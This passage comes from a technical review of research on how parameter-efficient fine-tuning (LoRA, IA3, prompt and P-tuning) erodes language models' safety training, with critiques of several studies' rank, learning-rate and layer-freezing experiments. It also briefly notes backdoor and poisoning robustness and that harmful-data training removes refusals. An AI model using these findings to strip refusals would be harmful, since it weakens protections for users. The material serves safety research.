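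The 11 categories of harmful request mostly follow the same pattern. P-tuning made models less safe in all 11 and prompt tuning in seven, whereas LoRA and IA3 both improved the scores for malware and physical harm. The exception was child abuse content, where all four methods lowered the score, so a model's total score can improve even as it becomes less safe in a category where users would least want that. However, each category has only 30 prompts, so the average drop of 4.9 points for child abuse content amounts to about one and a half answers.

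Training settings seemed to matter little. Taraghi and colleagues found no significant difference in safety between one pass and five, between the two datasets, or between learning rates that differed by a factor of 50. This is surprising, because Qi and colleagues saw the harmful-response rate roughly double when they raised the learning rate for full fine-tuning 2.5-fold. One possible reason is that the learning-rate test pools all four methods, so opposite effects on different methods, such as LoRA and P-tuning, could partly cancel. The higher rate also caused many of the failed runs that Taraghi and colleagues dropped.

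Pooling also affects the main result. Supervised fine-tuning on its own had a small but significant negative effect on safety (0.26), while DPO did not lower safety significantly. Most users who adapt a model with example answers are doing supervised fine-tuning, so the small decline is more relevant to them.

### What the filter removed

These results include only 235 of the 264 models. Ten failed, producing invalid numbers instead of next-token probabilities. Six of those were trained with DPO at the higher learning rate.

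Taraghi and colleagues then checked whether the other 254 models could still hold a conversation. OpenAI's GPT-4o rated, from 1 to 10, each model's answers to 100 prompts held out from that model's training set. They removed 19 models whose usefulness had dropped far below the rest. All 19 had ratings under 4, and the worst had lost 85% of its original rating.

Llama models with prompt tuning accounted for 13 of the 19 outliers and two of the ten outright failures, which left at most three of Llama's 18 prompt-tuning runs. Taraghi and colleagues report that Llama stayed about equally safe under all four methods, but for prompt tuning that claim rests on those few runs.

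Four more of the outliers were Gemma models with P-tuning, and the last two were Mistral models. At most two of the 19 outliers were therefore tuned with LoRA or IA3.

It is unclear how removing the broken models affects the ranking. Taraghi and colleagues acknowledge that if those models were also unsafe, their results understate the worst damage, but they add that nobody is likely to deploy such badly degraded models. However, Llama Guard 2 checks for prohibited content, which a model that answers every request with nonsense will rarely produce, so including the broken models might have made prompt tuning look safer than it does in their results. A method that ruins at least 15 out of 18 runs on a popular model isn't working as its users intend, and the safety table doesn't show this.

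The removals also change which models the ranking depends on. The tests compare methods only where all other settings match, so a Llama setting with no surviving prompt-tuning run drops out of any comparison that includes prompt tuning. Llama had the highest safety score before fine-tuning, and these comparisons rely mostly on the other three models, one of which was already unsafe at that point.

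### Models that start out unsafe

The four models had very different safety scores before fine-tuning. The third column of the table below gives the most each score could rise. To show how the starting point matters, the last column gives the calculated change in score if fine-tuning flipped a random 10% of all answers, from safe to unsafe or from unsafe to safe.

| Model | Score before fine-tuning | Largest possible gain | Change if 10% of answers flip |
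|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 93.94 | 6.06 | −8.8 |
| Gemma-7B | 92.12 | 7.88 | −8.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.94 | 16.06 | −6.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 55.15 | 44.85 | −1.0 |

The same disturbance lowers Llama's score by almost nine points and Mistral's by one, because Llama has few unsafe answers that could become safe, while Mistral has 148 out of 330. For the same reason, Mistral could quite possibly gain ten points, which is impossible for Llama. Taraghi and colleagues compare each model with its own starting point, which is better than comparing raw scores but doesn't remove this asymmetry.

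The safety gains from LoRA and IA3 came largely from Mistral, which became substantially safer under both methods, while Llama, Qwen and Gemma stayed about the same. Mistral's developers state that the model has no moderation mechanism, and Taraghi and colleagues conclude that it had no training specifically for safety. It is therefore not an aligned model in the sense used here, so an increase in its score can't show that LoRA preserves refusals. The increase may come from the training data, because ChatGPT's answers are often cautious and a model that never learned to refuse could pick up some of that caution by imitating them. Even the improved versions of Mistral scored below the lowest quarter of the other models' results.

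P-tuning had the opposite effect on Mistral, lowering its median score by as much as 20 points. Because Mistral's scores moved so far in both directions, it had the widest spread of any model, with a standard deviation of 14.81 points compared with 5.82 for Qwen.

Across the 11 request categories, Taraghi and colleagues found no significant correlation between the models' initial safety scores and how much those scores changed. For example, scores for tailored financial advice, the weakest category at 52.5, fell slightly instead of rising.

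Gemma was the only model with a statistically significant overall change in safety, a large decline (effect size 1.04). Its safety held steady under LoRA and IA3, fell slightly under prompt tuning and declined under P-tuning. Gemma had no DPO runs, so its average comes entirely from supervised fine-tuning, which was less safe than DPO overall. This could explain some of the gap between Gemma and the other models, but probably not much, since the two kinds of training differed by less than two points on average.

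Taraghi and colleagues conclude that the base model dominates the outcome. Their tests don't clearly support this, since the effect size is larger for the choice of method (0.35) than for the choice of model (0.24).

### Did LoRA and IA3 preserve safety or barely change the model?

A method can preserve a model's refusals simply by changing the model very little. Taraghi and colleagues attribute the difference between methods to where each one intervenes. They argue that LoRA and IA3 add a small set of weights and leave the core of the model largely untouched, while soft prompts change the input and the activations that follow from it, which can bypass the model's safety training. Their claim about LoRA and IA3 is doubtful, because both methods alter what the weight matrices compute in many layers, whereas soft prompts leave all the original weights unchanged.

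Another possible explanation is how the methods are initialized. LoRA and IA3 start with exactly the original model's behavior. Taraghi and colleagues initialized their soft prompts with random values, so those models already differed from the original before training. They suggest testing the effect of the starting values, since other researchers have found that adding unrelated tokens to a chat prompt can affect safety.

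The learning rate makes this explanation more plausible. With Adam, one training step moves each parameter by roughly the learning rate at most. Suppose the batch size was 8, which gives about 2,600 steps for one pass over 20,800 examples. At a rate of 0.00002, a parameter could then move by no more than about

2,600 × 0.00002 = 0.052

in one pass, and by about 0.26 in five. An IA3 multiplier, which starts at one, would end its first pass somewhere between 0.95 and 1.05, and most would move less, since successive steps often pull in different directions. A soft prompt would be just as stuck, but near a random starting point. If its entries began with a standard deviation of 1, a common default, a shift of 0.05 would leave them almost as random as before. Four of the six settings used this low rate. In those runs, the comparison may be largely between a model with a tiny edit and a model with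 noise in front of its input.

The evidence that fine-tuning left behavior mostly unchanged is stronger for IA3 than for LoRA. Taraghi and colleagues also tested the models on BBQ-Lite, a set of almost 16,000 multiple-choice questions about social groups. Some of these questions leave out the information needed to answer, so the correct choice is "unknown". IA3 caused no significant change on any of the four fairness measures, and it had the smallest spread in safety. However, it did shift the usefulness ratings by a small to medium amount (0.45).

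LoRA made the models significantly worse at questions that lack information, with an effect of 0.62, but did not lower their overall safety score. This is mild evidence that LoRA spared refusals in particular, since it changed the models enough to affect one test. LoRA did not significantly change the usefulness ratings. All four models could already chat, so the data may have had little to teach them, and ratings of ordinary conversation can't show whether the LoRA models learned anything a user would want.

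Among LoRA and IA3 models, those that became safer tended to become less accurate and less useful. Refusing more requests of every kind would produce this pattern, though Taraghi and colleagues did not test for that directly. Among the soft-prompt models, safety and usefulness rose and fell together. Taraghi and colleagues take this to mean that soft prompts are better at aligning the two, but general damage to the models would explain it just as well, since a model that has partly lost its ability to converse may also have lost its ability to recognize a harmful request.

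### Coding data

Since both datasets consist of conversations, Taraghi and colleagues fine-tuned 96 more models on CodeAlpaca, a set of programming instructions and answers. These models were less safe than the originals, with a medium effect size (0.52). Their scores changed significantly in nine of the 11 categories. The two exceptions, malware and tailored financial advice, had the lowest scores before fine-tuning and so had the least room to fall.

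Safety did not differ significantly between the coding runs and conversational runs that used the same settings. This comparison is fairer than one with the whole set of conversational runs, which included DPO and a wider mix of settings. Safety declined significantly for coding and not for that whole set, but this doesn't show that coding data are riskier. The matched result suggests that safety erosion doesn't depend on training data that resemble the harmful requests. These tests pool all four methods, so they don't help rank them.

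### Rankings in other studies

Soft prompts were not the riskier choice in other experiments. In the Alpaca runs of Qi and colleagues, LoRA, prefix tuning and LLaMA-Adapter (which counts as a soft-prompt method here, despite its name) were within 1.6 points of one another. On the adversarial identity data, LoRA was by far the least safe of the three and prefix tuning the safest.

Qi and colleagues also trained their soft prompts for prefix tuning and LLaMA-Adapter at a learning rate of 0.01, which is ten times the highest rate Taraghi and colleagues used and 500 times the lowest. Their soft prompts could therefore move much further from their starting values. If random starting values caused much of the damage in Taraghi and colleagues' study, LLaMA-Adapter would have avoided it, because its gate starts at zero. Prefix tuning and prompt tuning are also different methods, and no study covered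 here tests both under the same conditions.

For the Llama family, the disagreement is smaller than it looks. Qi and colleagues found that three methods eroded Llama-2's safety about equally, and Taraghi and colleagues found that four methods left Llama-3's safety about equally intact. Neither result is a reason to prefer one method over another when fine-tuning Llama on harmless data. The two studies differ on how much safety is lost, and they used different models, data, learning rates and judges.

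Comparisons of several PEFT methods on harmless data seem to be rare, and the only other recent one covered here is in *SaLoRA*. It compares LoRA with two of its variants, DoRA and PiSSA. DoRA learns the size and direction of the weights separately, and Luo and colleagues also tested PiSSA. All three methods weakened the safety of every model tested, including some with harmful-response rates of 0.0% before fine-tuning. Since all three are forms of LoRA, the experiment doesn't show whether soft prompts are better or worse. But it contradicts the more hopeful reading of Taraghi and colleagues, in which LoRA leaves safety unchanged or slightly improves it. Their LoRA runs used a low rank, mostly a low learning rate, and data that may have taught the models little, so a user whose training changes the model more may not get the same result.

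## Experiments that vary adapter rank and target modules

Taraghi and colleagues ran their main LoRA experiments at rank 4, so those results can't show whether the low rank kept the models safe. LoRA restricts an update by limiting its rank and the modules it applies to. If that restriction protects refusals, a lower rank or fewer target modules should erode safety less. An experimenter can test this by changing one setting and holding the rest constant, but changing the rank also changes the size of the update and how quickly the model learns.

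### What else changes with the rank

When raising the rank r, an experimenter can keep the scaling factor α fixed, which lowers the multiplier α/r, or set α equal to r, which keeps the multiplier at 1.

The first training step shows how much this matters. B starts at zero, so small changes to A have no effect on the output yet, and the step changes only B. Adam moves each entry of B by roughly the learning rate, in the direction that lowers the loss. If bᵢ is the i-th column of B and aᵢ is the i-th row of A, the update after this step is

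ΔW = (α/r) · (b₁a₁ + b₂a₂ + … + bᵣaᵣ)

All r terms are about the same size, because the entries of B have all moved by the same amount and the rows of A are random draws from one distribution. Random rows of 4096 numbers are also nearly at right angles to one another, so by Pythagoras's theorem the sum is about √r times as large as a single term. The size of the update is therefore proportional to (α/r) × √r, or α/√r. But each term lowers the loss by about the same amount, and these reductions add up, so the total reduction is proportional to (α/r) × r, or α.

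The table applies these two rules. Sizes and falls in loss are relative to rank 4 under the same choice of α.

| Rank | α = 16: multiplier | α = 16: size of update | α = 16: fall in loss | α = r: multiplier | α = r: size of update | α = r: fall in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 16 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 64 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 16 |

With α fixed, a higher-rank adapter makes the same initial progress on the task with a smaller update. With α = r, a higher-rank adapter makes a larger update and learns much faster. Neither design isolates the effect of the number of directions. Dividing α by √r instead of r would keep the first update the same size at every rank, but the model would still learn faster at higher ranks.

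These figures hold only for the first step. Later steps also change A, and a model that has nearly fitted its data changes little at any rank. Hu and colleagues found that GPT-3's trained rank-4 update was 1.9 times as large as its rank-64 update. The table's factor of 4 is in the same direction but larger.

A higher rank can also help a model learn more by the end of training. *SaLoRA* reports results for Llama-2-7B-Chat fine-tuned with LoRA on about 15,000 commonsense-reasoning examples. Average accuracy across eight sets of test questions was 59.2% at rank 16, 60.5% at rank 32 and 62.8% at rank 64. If the rank-64 model had also been less safe, the extra learning would have been as good an explanation as the extra directions in which its weights could change.

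### Changing PEFT settings at a low learning rate

In an appendix, Taraghi and colleagues reran part of their study with other PEFT settings. They trained all four models for five passes over UltraFeedback at a learning rate of 0.00002, with three runs per setting, producing 84 additional models. They kept α at 16 throughout, so the LoRA multiplier fell as the rank rose. The last column shows the average change in the safety score.

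| Method | Setting | Change in safety score |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA | Rank 4 (multiplier 4) | +4.9 |
| LoRA | Rank 8 (multiplier 2) | +6.1 |
| LoRA | Rank 16 (multiplier 1) | +7.1 |
| Prompt tuning | 20 trained vectors | −6.3 |
| Prompt tuning | 50 trained vectors | −8.2 |
| Prompt tuning | 100 trained vectors | −13.2 |
| P-tuning | 20 trained vectors | −15.3 |
| P-tuning | 50 trained vectors | +2.3 |
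| P-tuning | 100 trained vectors | +2.6 |
| IA3 | Query, value and feed-forward | +0.98 |
| IA3 | Key, value and feed-forward | +0.91 |

LoRA raised the average safety score at every rank, and raised it more at higher ranks. If a low rank protected refusals, the score should have risen more at lower ranks. However, the multiplier was four times as large at rank 4 as at rank 16, so the rank-4 models probably received larger updates, which could explain the trend equally well.

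The trend is also weak. The gap between ranks 4 and 16 is 2.2 points, or about 29 of the 1,320 answers that the four models gave in each round of testing. That is around 1.7 standard errors if the repeated runs count as one. A second judge, GPT-4.1, also labeled more answers unsafe at rank 4 (15.8%) than at rank 8 (14.1%). Mistral, which had no specific safety training, accounted for much of LoRA's gain in the main study and may have done so here too.

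Taraghi and colleagues found no significant difference in safety between any two settings, but their pairwise test could not have found one. They averaged the three runs for each model, which left only four pairs to compare. With four pairs, the smallest two-sided p-value the Wilcoxon signed-rank test can produce is 2/2⁴, or 0.125.

Prompt tuning became less safe as the number of trained vectors rose from 20 to 100 (about 82,000 to 410,000 parameters for Llama-3-8B). This fits the idea that training fewer parameters does less harm, but the longer prompts also seem to have damaged the models in general. Accuracy on BBQ-Lite, a set of questions about social groups, fell along with safety. On questions that lack the information needed to answer, it dropped by 9 points with 20 vectors and 33 points with 100. General damage is plausible if the vectors were still close to their random starting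 values, since a longer prompt would then add more noise before the input.

The prompt-tuning comparison may also be uneven. For 20 vectors, Taraghi and colleagues excluded badly broken models from the averages, and most of the models excluded in the main study were Llama models with prompt tuning. They don't mention applying the same filter for 50 and 100 vectors.

Raising the number of P-tuning vectors from 20 to 50 turned the largest loss of safety in the table into a small gain. This 17.5-point change is larger than the gap between LoRA and prompt tuning in the same experiment. Taraghi and colleagues conclude that these settings change the size of the effects without reversing their main findings, but the effect on P-tuning's average safety did reverse. Their main study used 20 vectors, so its finding that P-tuning is the riskiest method may apply only to short prompts.

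Attaching IA3's rescaling vectors to the keys instead of the queries changed the safety score by 0.07 points, or about one answer in 1,320. IA3 barely affected safety with either placement, so this experiment had little chance of detecting an effect of placement.

### Ranks 16 to 64 at a higher learning rate

*SaLoRA* reports much less favorable results for LoRA. The researchers fine-tuned four models for one pass over Alpaca, with a batch size of 16 and a learning rate of 0.0002, ten times the rate in the appendix runs above. They then gave the models harmful prompts from AdvBench and used Llama Guard 3 to judge the answers.

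| Model | Before fine-tuning | LoRA, rank 16 | LoRA, rank 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0.0% | 23.7% | 31.7% |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 0.0% | 15.7% | 13.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.4% | 11.7% | 8.7% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 47.8% | 82.5% | 71.7% |

Every model's harmful-response rate rose after fine-tuning, by 7 to 35 points. Doubling the rank had no consistent effect, as the rate rose by 8 points for the smaller Llama-2 model and fell by 2 to 11 points for the other three.

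The paper doesn't give the number of test prompts, but the lowest nonzero rate in its tables is 0.7%, which suggests about 140. With 140 prompts, the 8-point rise for Llama-2-7B is about 1.5 standard errors and the 11-point fall for Mistral is a little over two. These standard errors reflect only the choice of prompts, not variation between training runs, and each rate seems to come from a single run, so differences of this size between two ranks could be mostly noise.

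The same experiment included two LoRA variants, DoRA and PiSSA, which add eight more comparisons of rank 16 with rank 32. PiSSA was slightly more harmful at rank 32 for all four models, while DoRA was more harmful for two models and less harmful for the other two. Across all 12 comparisons, the rate rose in seven and fell in five, and the average change was 0.2 points.

The researchers also trained at rank 64 on the commonsense data, which allows a wider comparison. The model is Llama-2-7B-Chat, and accuracy is the average over the eight question sets.

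| Rank | LoRA: harmful | LoRA: accuracy | DoRA: harmful | DoRA: accuracy | PiSSA: harmful | PiSSA: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7.8% | 59.2% | 2.9% | 61.3% | 5.8% | 61.2% |
| 32 | 5.8% | 60.5% | 7.8% | 61.9% | 9.4% | 61.9% |
| 64 | 8.5% | 62.8% | 9.4% | 63.5% | 10.1% | 65.9% |

Ordinary LoRA shows no trend with rank, since its highest and lowest rates differ by about four answers. DoRA and PiSSA became less safe as the rank rose, but also more accurate. Higher ranks may have reduced safety by giving the update more directions, by making it larger, or by letting the model learn more from the data. These results can't separate the three explanations, especially since the paper writes the update as BA, with no scaling factor, and gives no value for α.

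The training data affected the harmful-response rate much more than the rank did. At rank 32, Llama-2-7B-Chat's rate was 31.7% after fine-tuning on Alpaca and 5.8% after fine-tuning on the commonsense data.

*SaLoRA* and Taraghi and colleagues report opposite results for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3. In *SaLoRA*, its harmful-response rate rose from 47.8% to 82.5% with LoRA at rank 16, but Taraghi and colleagues found that LoRA made it substantially safer. Rank is unlikely to explain the difference, because Taraghi and colleagues also tested rank 16 and saw an average gain in safety across their four models. The studies differ in learning rate, training data, benchmark and judge. The training data may matter most, since the UltraChat and UltraFeedback data used by Taraghi and colleagues could have made Mistral more cautious than the Alpaca data used in *SaLoRA* did.

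*SaLoRA* also examined the activations of Llama-2-7B-Chat with a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of a layer's activations. One probe per layer was trained on the original model to distinguish harmful prompts, paired with their safe answers, from benign ones. The same probes were then applied to models fine-tuned with LoRA at several ranks, and their accuracy fell by more than 10 points at every layer. The paper concludes that LoRA changes how the model represents harmful prompts, so the model's original safety mechanism no longer activates.

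The fall in accuracy shows that the activations moved, but the model may still be able to distinguish harmful prompts from benign ones. A probe has a fixed cutoff between its two classes. If fine-tuning shifted all the activations in the same direction, many prompts would cross the cutoff even though the two groups remained as far apart as before. Retraining the probes on the fine-tuned models would help show whether the model lost the distinction or the activations only shifted.

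### Does a low rank offer any protection?

Several papers conclude that PEFT offers little protection against the loss of safety. *Safe LoRA* describes this loss as a consistent finding across full fine-tuning, LoRA, adapters and prefix tuning, but it is summarizing earlier work and does not test rank. *Few-Shot Truly Benign DPO Attack for Jailbreaking LLMs* concludes that PEFT's efficiency does not imply lower vulnerability, because its attack succeeded more often with LoRA than with full fine-tuning. *SaLoRA* provides better evidence for harmless data, because it tests four models and several ranks.

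*SaLoRA* shows that a rank of 16 does not prevent safety erosion. But neither *SaLoRA* nor the study by Taraghi and colleagues tested full fine-tuning, so their rank experiments don't show whether a low rank preserves safety better than updating every weight does.

There is some evidence that LoRA helps image generators keep their safety training. *SPQR* (2025) is a benchmark that measures how well text-to-image models keep this training after further training on harmless images and captions. LoRA models were often as robust as fully fine-tuned models, or more so. Among the ranks tested (4, 8 and 16), higher ranks eroded safety more. The researchers suggest that harmless training data produce only weak gradients along the directions that matter for safety, so a small update mostly avoids them. These results may not apply to chat models, which express their safety training by refusing in words.

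Rank had mixed effects in experiments with other goals. In *Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?* (2025), a higher rank made models more resistant to poisoned data meant to reduce their general accuracy, but less resistant to backdoors, which make a model misbehave when its input contains a hidden trigger. In *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, which used LoRA to add safety training, rank had a slight effect, and very large ranks weakened the safety improvement. These results give no general reason to think a lower rank is safer.

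The experiments on harmless data also don't test the lowest ranks, where protection would be most likely. The lowest rank was 16 in *SaLoRA* and 4 in the runs by Taraghi and colleagues, and those runs used a learning rate so low that the models may have changed little at any rank. Experiments on adding refusals don't fill this gap. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) shows that LoRA can add refusals to a reasoning model, but the researchers warn that this differs from fine-tuning an already aligned model for a task.

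### How target modules change the parameter count

Adding target modules also adds trained parameters, so a simple comparison of target modules mixes the effect of the update's location with the effect of its parameter count. Each layer of Llama-2-7B has four 4096 × 4096 attention matrices and three feed-forward matrices with dimensions 4096 and 11,008. A rank-r adapter on an n_in × n_out matrix has r × (n_in + n_out) parameters, which gives the counts in the table. The last column is the rank at which each choice of modules comes closest to the 8.4 million parameters of the first row.

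| Target modules | Matrices per layer | Parameters at rank 16 | Weights changed after merging | Rank for about 8.4 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query and value | 2 | 8.4 million | About 15% | 16 |
| All attention | 4 | 16.8 million | About 30% | 8 |
| All feed-forward | 3 | 23.2 million | Over 60% | 6 |
| All seven | 7 | 40.0 million | Over 90% | 3 |

Targeting all seven matrices at rank 16 trains almost five times as many parameters as targeting only the query and value matrices. Comparing attention with feed-forward matrices at the same rank is also uneven, because the feed-forward adapters have 38% more parameters. To test placement alone, an experimenter could lower the rank to 3 when targeting all seven. But with α fixed at 16, this would raise the multiplier (α divided by rank) from 1 to 5.3, so α would have to be lowered too.

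Comparing separate studies of Llama-2-7B-Chat doesn't settle the effect of target modules either. The rank-32 LoRA model in *SaLoRA* had 16.8 million trained parameters, which matches adapters on two attention matrices per layer, and gave harmful answers to 31.7% of prompts. The LoRA model of Luo and colleagues, with adapters in the attention and feed-forward layers, had 320 million trained parameters and gave harmful answers to 2.4%. But the learning rates, batch sizes, data and judges also differed, which probably explains most of the gap.

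*SPQR* tests placement more directly, though again for image models. One arm trained only the cross-attention layers, which connect the text prompt to the image. LoRA models were also often at least as robust as these models. Restricting training to these layers therefore did not reliably produce more robust models than restricting the rank.

### Freezing the layers that recognize harmful requests

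If a model's safety depends on a small part of its weights, protecting that part could matter more than limiting the number of trained parameters. In *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2024) looked for such a part in four chat models: Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Llama-2-7b-chat, Gemma-2b-it and Phi-3-mini.

Li and colleagues placed normal and malicious requests inside the same template, so every prompt ended with the same token. The vector for that token starts out identical in every prompt, so any later difference must come from the earlier tokens. At each layer, they compared the vectors for pairs of requests. In the first few layers, a normal and a malicious request produced vectors about as similar as those of two normal requests. Starting at a middle layer, the vectors for normal and malicious requests began to diverge, and the gap widened before leveling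 off. Before alignment, three of these models showed no such gap, which suggests that safety training created it.

This shows where the model starts to treat the two kinds of request differently, but not that those layers cause it to refuse. Li and colleagues therefore also multiplied the weights of layers 7 to 12 in Llama-3-8B-Instruct by 1.2, and the number of malicious requests that the model was inclined to answer fell from 29 to 9. To set the exact boundaries, they measured how often each model refused harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) lists the final ranges as layers 6 to 12 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 6 to 14 for Llama-2-7b-chat, both of which have 32 layers.

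Li and colleagues then fine-tuned the models with these layers frozen. They report that this preserved safety much better than full fine-tuning on both harmless and potentially harmful data, without a loss in task performance. Freezing other layers, they report, did not protect the models effectively. This comparison helps separate the effect of which layers are trained from the effect of how many parameters are trained. Freezing layers 6 to 12 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct still leaves 25 of its 32 layers free to change, which is far more of the model than LoRA changes when it targets only the query and value matrices.

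Low-rank training on harmful data also removes refusals. Lee and colleagues found that freezing layers did not reliably prevent this, whether they froze the layers tied to refusal or the same number of other layers. So even if Li and colleagues are right about harmless data, freezing layers may not protect a model against an attacker.

A frozen layer can also behave differently after fine-tuning because its inputs can change. If fine-tuning changes layers 0 to 5, then layers 6 to 12 receive different activations and may no longer detect a harmful request. The layers after 12 can also learn to respond differently to the output of layers 6 to 12. Attaching LoRA everywhere except the safety layers therefore keeps ΔW = 0 in those layers but does not keep their inputs from changing.

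Researchers also disagree about which layers matter most for safety. Taraghi and colleagues cite earlier work that places the safety neurons of Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B mainly in deeper layers and those of Gemma-7B in the first and last layers. They suggest this difference could explain why Gemma lost the most safety in their study. If the location varies this much between models, a fixed rule such as "train only the late layers" is unlikely to work for all of them.

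### Freezing individual units

Li and Kim (2024), in *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis*, argue that safety depends on individual neurons and channels spread through the model, and that whole layers are too coarse a unit of analysis. They scored each neuron and channel on a set of safety prompts and a set of general prompts, giving high scores to those whose activations varied a lot across the prompts and were multiplied by large weights. They then sorted the neurons and channels by whether they mattered only for safety, only for general usefulness, for both, or for neither.

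The researchers checked the groups of units by removing them one at a time. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, removing the safety-only units, which made up 1.3% of the total, raised the average attack success rate from 10% to 66%, while average accuracy on ordinary tests fell by only about 1.3 points. Removing the 14.8% of units that mattered for neither safety nor usefulness raised the attack success rate by only 4.6 points. Units that mattered for both made up about 71% of the model.

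When Li and Kim fine-tuned the model on Dolly, more than half of the safety-only units came to serve general usefulness as well, and some of the shared units came to serve usefulness alone. This suggests that harmless fine-tuning erodes safety partly by reusing units that the model previously needed for refusing.

They then froze the safety-only units and some or all of the shared ones during fine-tuning. The smaller set was about 7% of Llama-2's units and the larger about 72%. The table shows harmful-response rates on HEx-PHI, counting only responses that GPT-4 gave the top score of 5.

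| Model and data | Before | No units frozen | Safety-only units and 6% shared | Safety-only and all shared units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% | 7.2% | 4.5% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, Dolly | 0.3% | 18.8% | 10.6% | 9.0% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Alpaca | 3.0% | 23.0% | 19.4% | 18.7% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Dolly | 3.0% | 37.2% | 28.2% | 23.6% |

For Llama-2, freezing about 7% of the units roughly halved the harmful-response rate. The drops were 8 to 9 points, at least three times their standard errors. Freezing ten times as many units reduced the rate by only another 2 to 3 points, which could be due to chance. If the benefit came only from training fewer parameters, freezing the larger set should have helped more. This is good evidence that which units were frozen mattered more than how many parameters were trained.

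The frozen models probably didn't stay safer just because they learned less. Li and Kim doubled the number of training passes for these models, so that their final training loss was no higher than that of the ordinary fine-tuned models. This doesn't guarantee equal performance on new examples, but few of the other experiments on harmless data control for how much the models learn at all.

The protection was only partial, and it was weaker for Llama-3. On Alpaca, the smaller frozen set lowered Llama-3's rate by 3.6 points, about one standard error. Li and Kim lacked the computing power to repeat the full procedure for Llama-3. Instead, they froze its first 12 blocks and gave it one pass of training with the larger frozen set before switching to the smaller one, so it is unclear whether the weaker result is due to the model or the procedure.

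Li and Kim tested whether their method worked merely because it changed less of the model by comparing it with PEFT, which freezes all the original weights. On Dolly, the harmful-response rate was 18.8% after full fine-tuning, 27.2% after LoRA, 27.9% after LLaMA-Adapter and 26.5% after prefix tuning. The three PEFT methods were also worse than full fine-tuning on Alpaca, in results that Li and Kim reuse from Qi and colleagues. Li and Kim conclude that their method works because it freezes the right units.

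PEFT is a poor control for this purpose because LoRA's added update can change what a safety unit computes, whereas Li and Kim's method prevents any change to the units it protects. The PEFT runs may also have used a different learning rate and batch size from the full fine-tuning runs, as in the 2023 experiment.

A better control would freeze a random 7% of the units and train the rest in the same way for the same number of passes. If freezing the random set gave no protection, that would confirm that the choice of units was responsible. The same design would work for LoRA, with adapters of equal total size attached to safety-critical matrices in one condition and to randomly chosen matrices in the other, using the same α/r and several seeds for each.

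## Comparisons at equal task performance

One method can look safer than another only because its model learned less. Li and Kim used extra training passes to guard against this, and Luo and colleagues compared the quality of their models' summaries, but most of the other comparisons include no measure of how much each model learned.

### What a fair comparison holds equal

A fair comparison uses models that perform equally well on the fine-tuning task, measured on examples left out of training. For example, an experimenter can use both LoRA and full fine-tuning to train a model to solve school math problems, save a copy (a *checkpoint*) after each pass through the data, and measure each checkpoint's accuracy and harmful-response rate. If LoRA checkpoints give fewer harmful answers than full fine-tuning checkpoints of the same accuracy, LoRA preserves safety better. If they are equally harmful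 at equal accuracy, LoRA only learns more slowly, and the user could get the same safety from full fine-tuning by stopping sooner.

Each method also needs a suitable learning rate, which default settings don't guarantee. The best evidence comes from *LoRA Without Regret*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025. The company trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models with full fine-tuning and with LoRA at ranks from 1 to 512, trying a range of learning rates for every condition. On instruction and reasoning datasets of ordinary size, high-rank LoRA reached about the same loss as full fine-tuning, but its best learning rate was about ten times as high. For runs shorter than about 100 steps, it seemed to be closer to 15 times as high, although Thinking Machines calls that evidence anecdotal.

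The factor of ten isn't a law, because the learning rate is only one of the settings that determine how fast LoRA learns. At the start of training, the size of its updates depends on the product

α × (scale of A's starting entries) × (learning rate of B)

Two LoRA learning rates are comparable only if α and the initialization also match. Thinking Machines used α = 32 and the standard initialization throughout.

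Luo and colleagues trained LoRA and full fine-tuning at the same learning rate, in runs of about 115 steps, so LoRA may have had a tenth or less of its best learning rate. That could explain its lower rate of harmful responses as well as a protective effect of low rank could. The large batch size may have further limited LoRA's learning, since Thinking Machines found that in some settings larger batches hurt LoRA's loss more than full fine-tuning's. Qi and colleagues gave LoRA a learning rate five times that of full fine-tuning, which is closer to the best ratio, and didn't find LoRA safer.

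Target modules matter for the same reason. In the Thinking Machines experiments on Llama-3.1-8B, LoRA on the attention matrices alone (rank 256, 250 million parameters) learned much less than LoRA on the feed-forward matrices alone (rank 128, 240 million parameters). Many safety experiments attach LoRA only to the query and value matrices, so their LoRA models may have learned less than fully fine-tuned models would have.

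Thinking Machines ran no safety tests. Its results show that parameter-efficient and full fine-tuning can reach equal task performance, at least on datasets of moderate size, so researchers could test whether the two methods still differ in safety when their performance is matched.

### LoRA learns less and forgets less

LoRA may still preserve safety better than full fine-tuning at equal task performance. Safety erosion resembles forgetting, the loss of abilities a model had before fine-tuning, and LoRA usually causes less forgetting.

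The claim goes back to *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024), which compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on programming and mathematics. The researchers trained models on either up to 20 billion tokens of raw text or roughly 100,000 pairs of instructions and answers. They tested the models on abilities they had before fine-tuning, so a higher score means less forgetting.

| Training | Full fine-tuning | LoRA |
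|---|---|---|
| Programming, raw text | 0.545 | 0.617 (rank 256) |
| Programming, instructions | 0.414 | 0.509 (rank 64) |
| Mathematics, raw text | 0.613 | 0.616 (rank 256) |
| Mathematics, instructions | 0.559 | 0.567 (rank 256) |

LoRA forgot much less than full fine-tuning after training on programming, but at rank 256 it forgot nearly as much after training on mathematics. Forgetting tended to increase with longer training, and the paper concludes that rank controls how much LoRA forgets.

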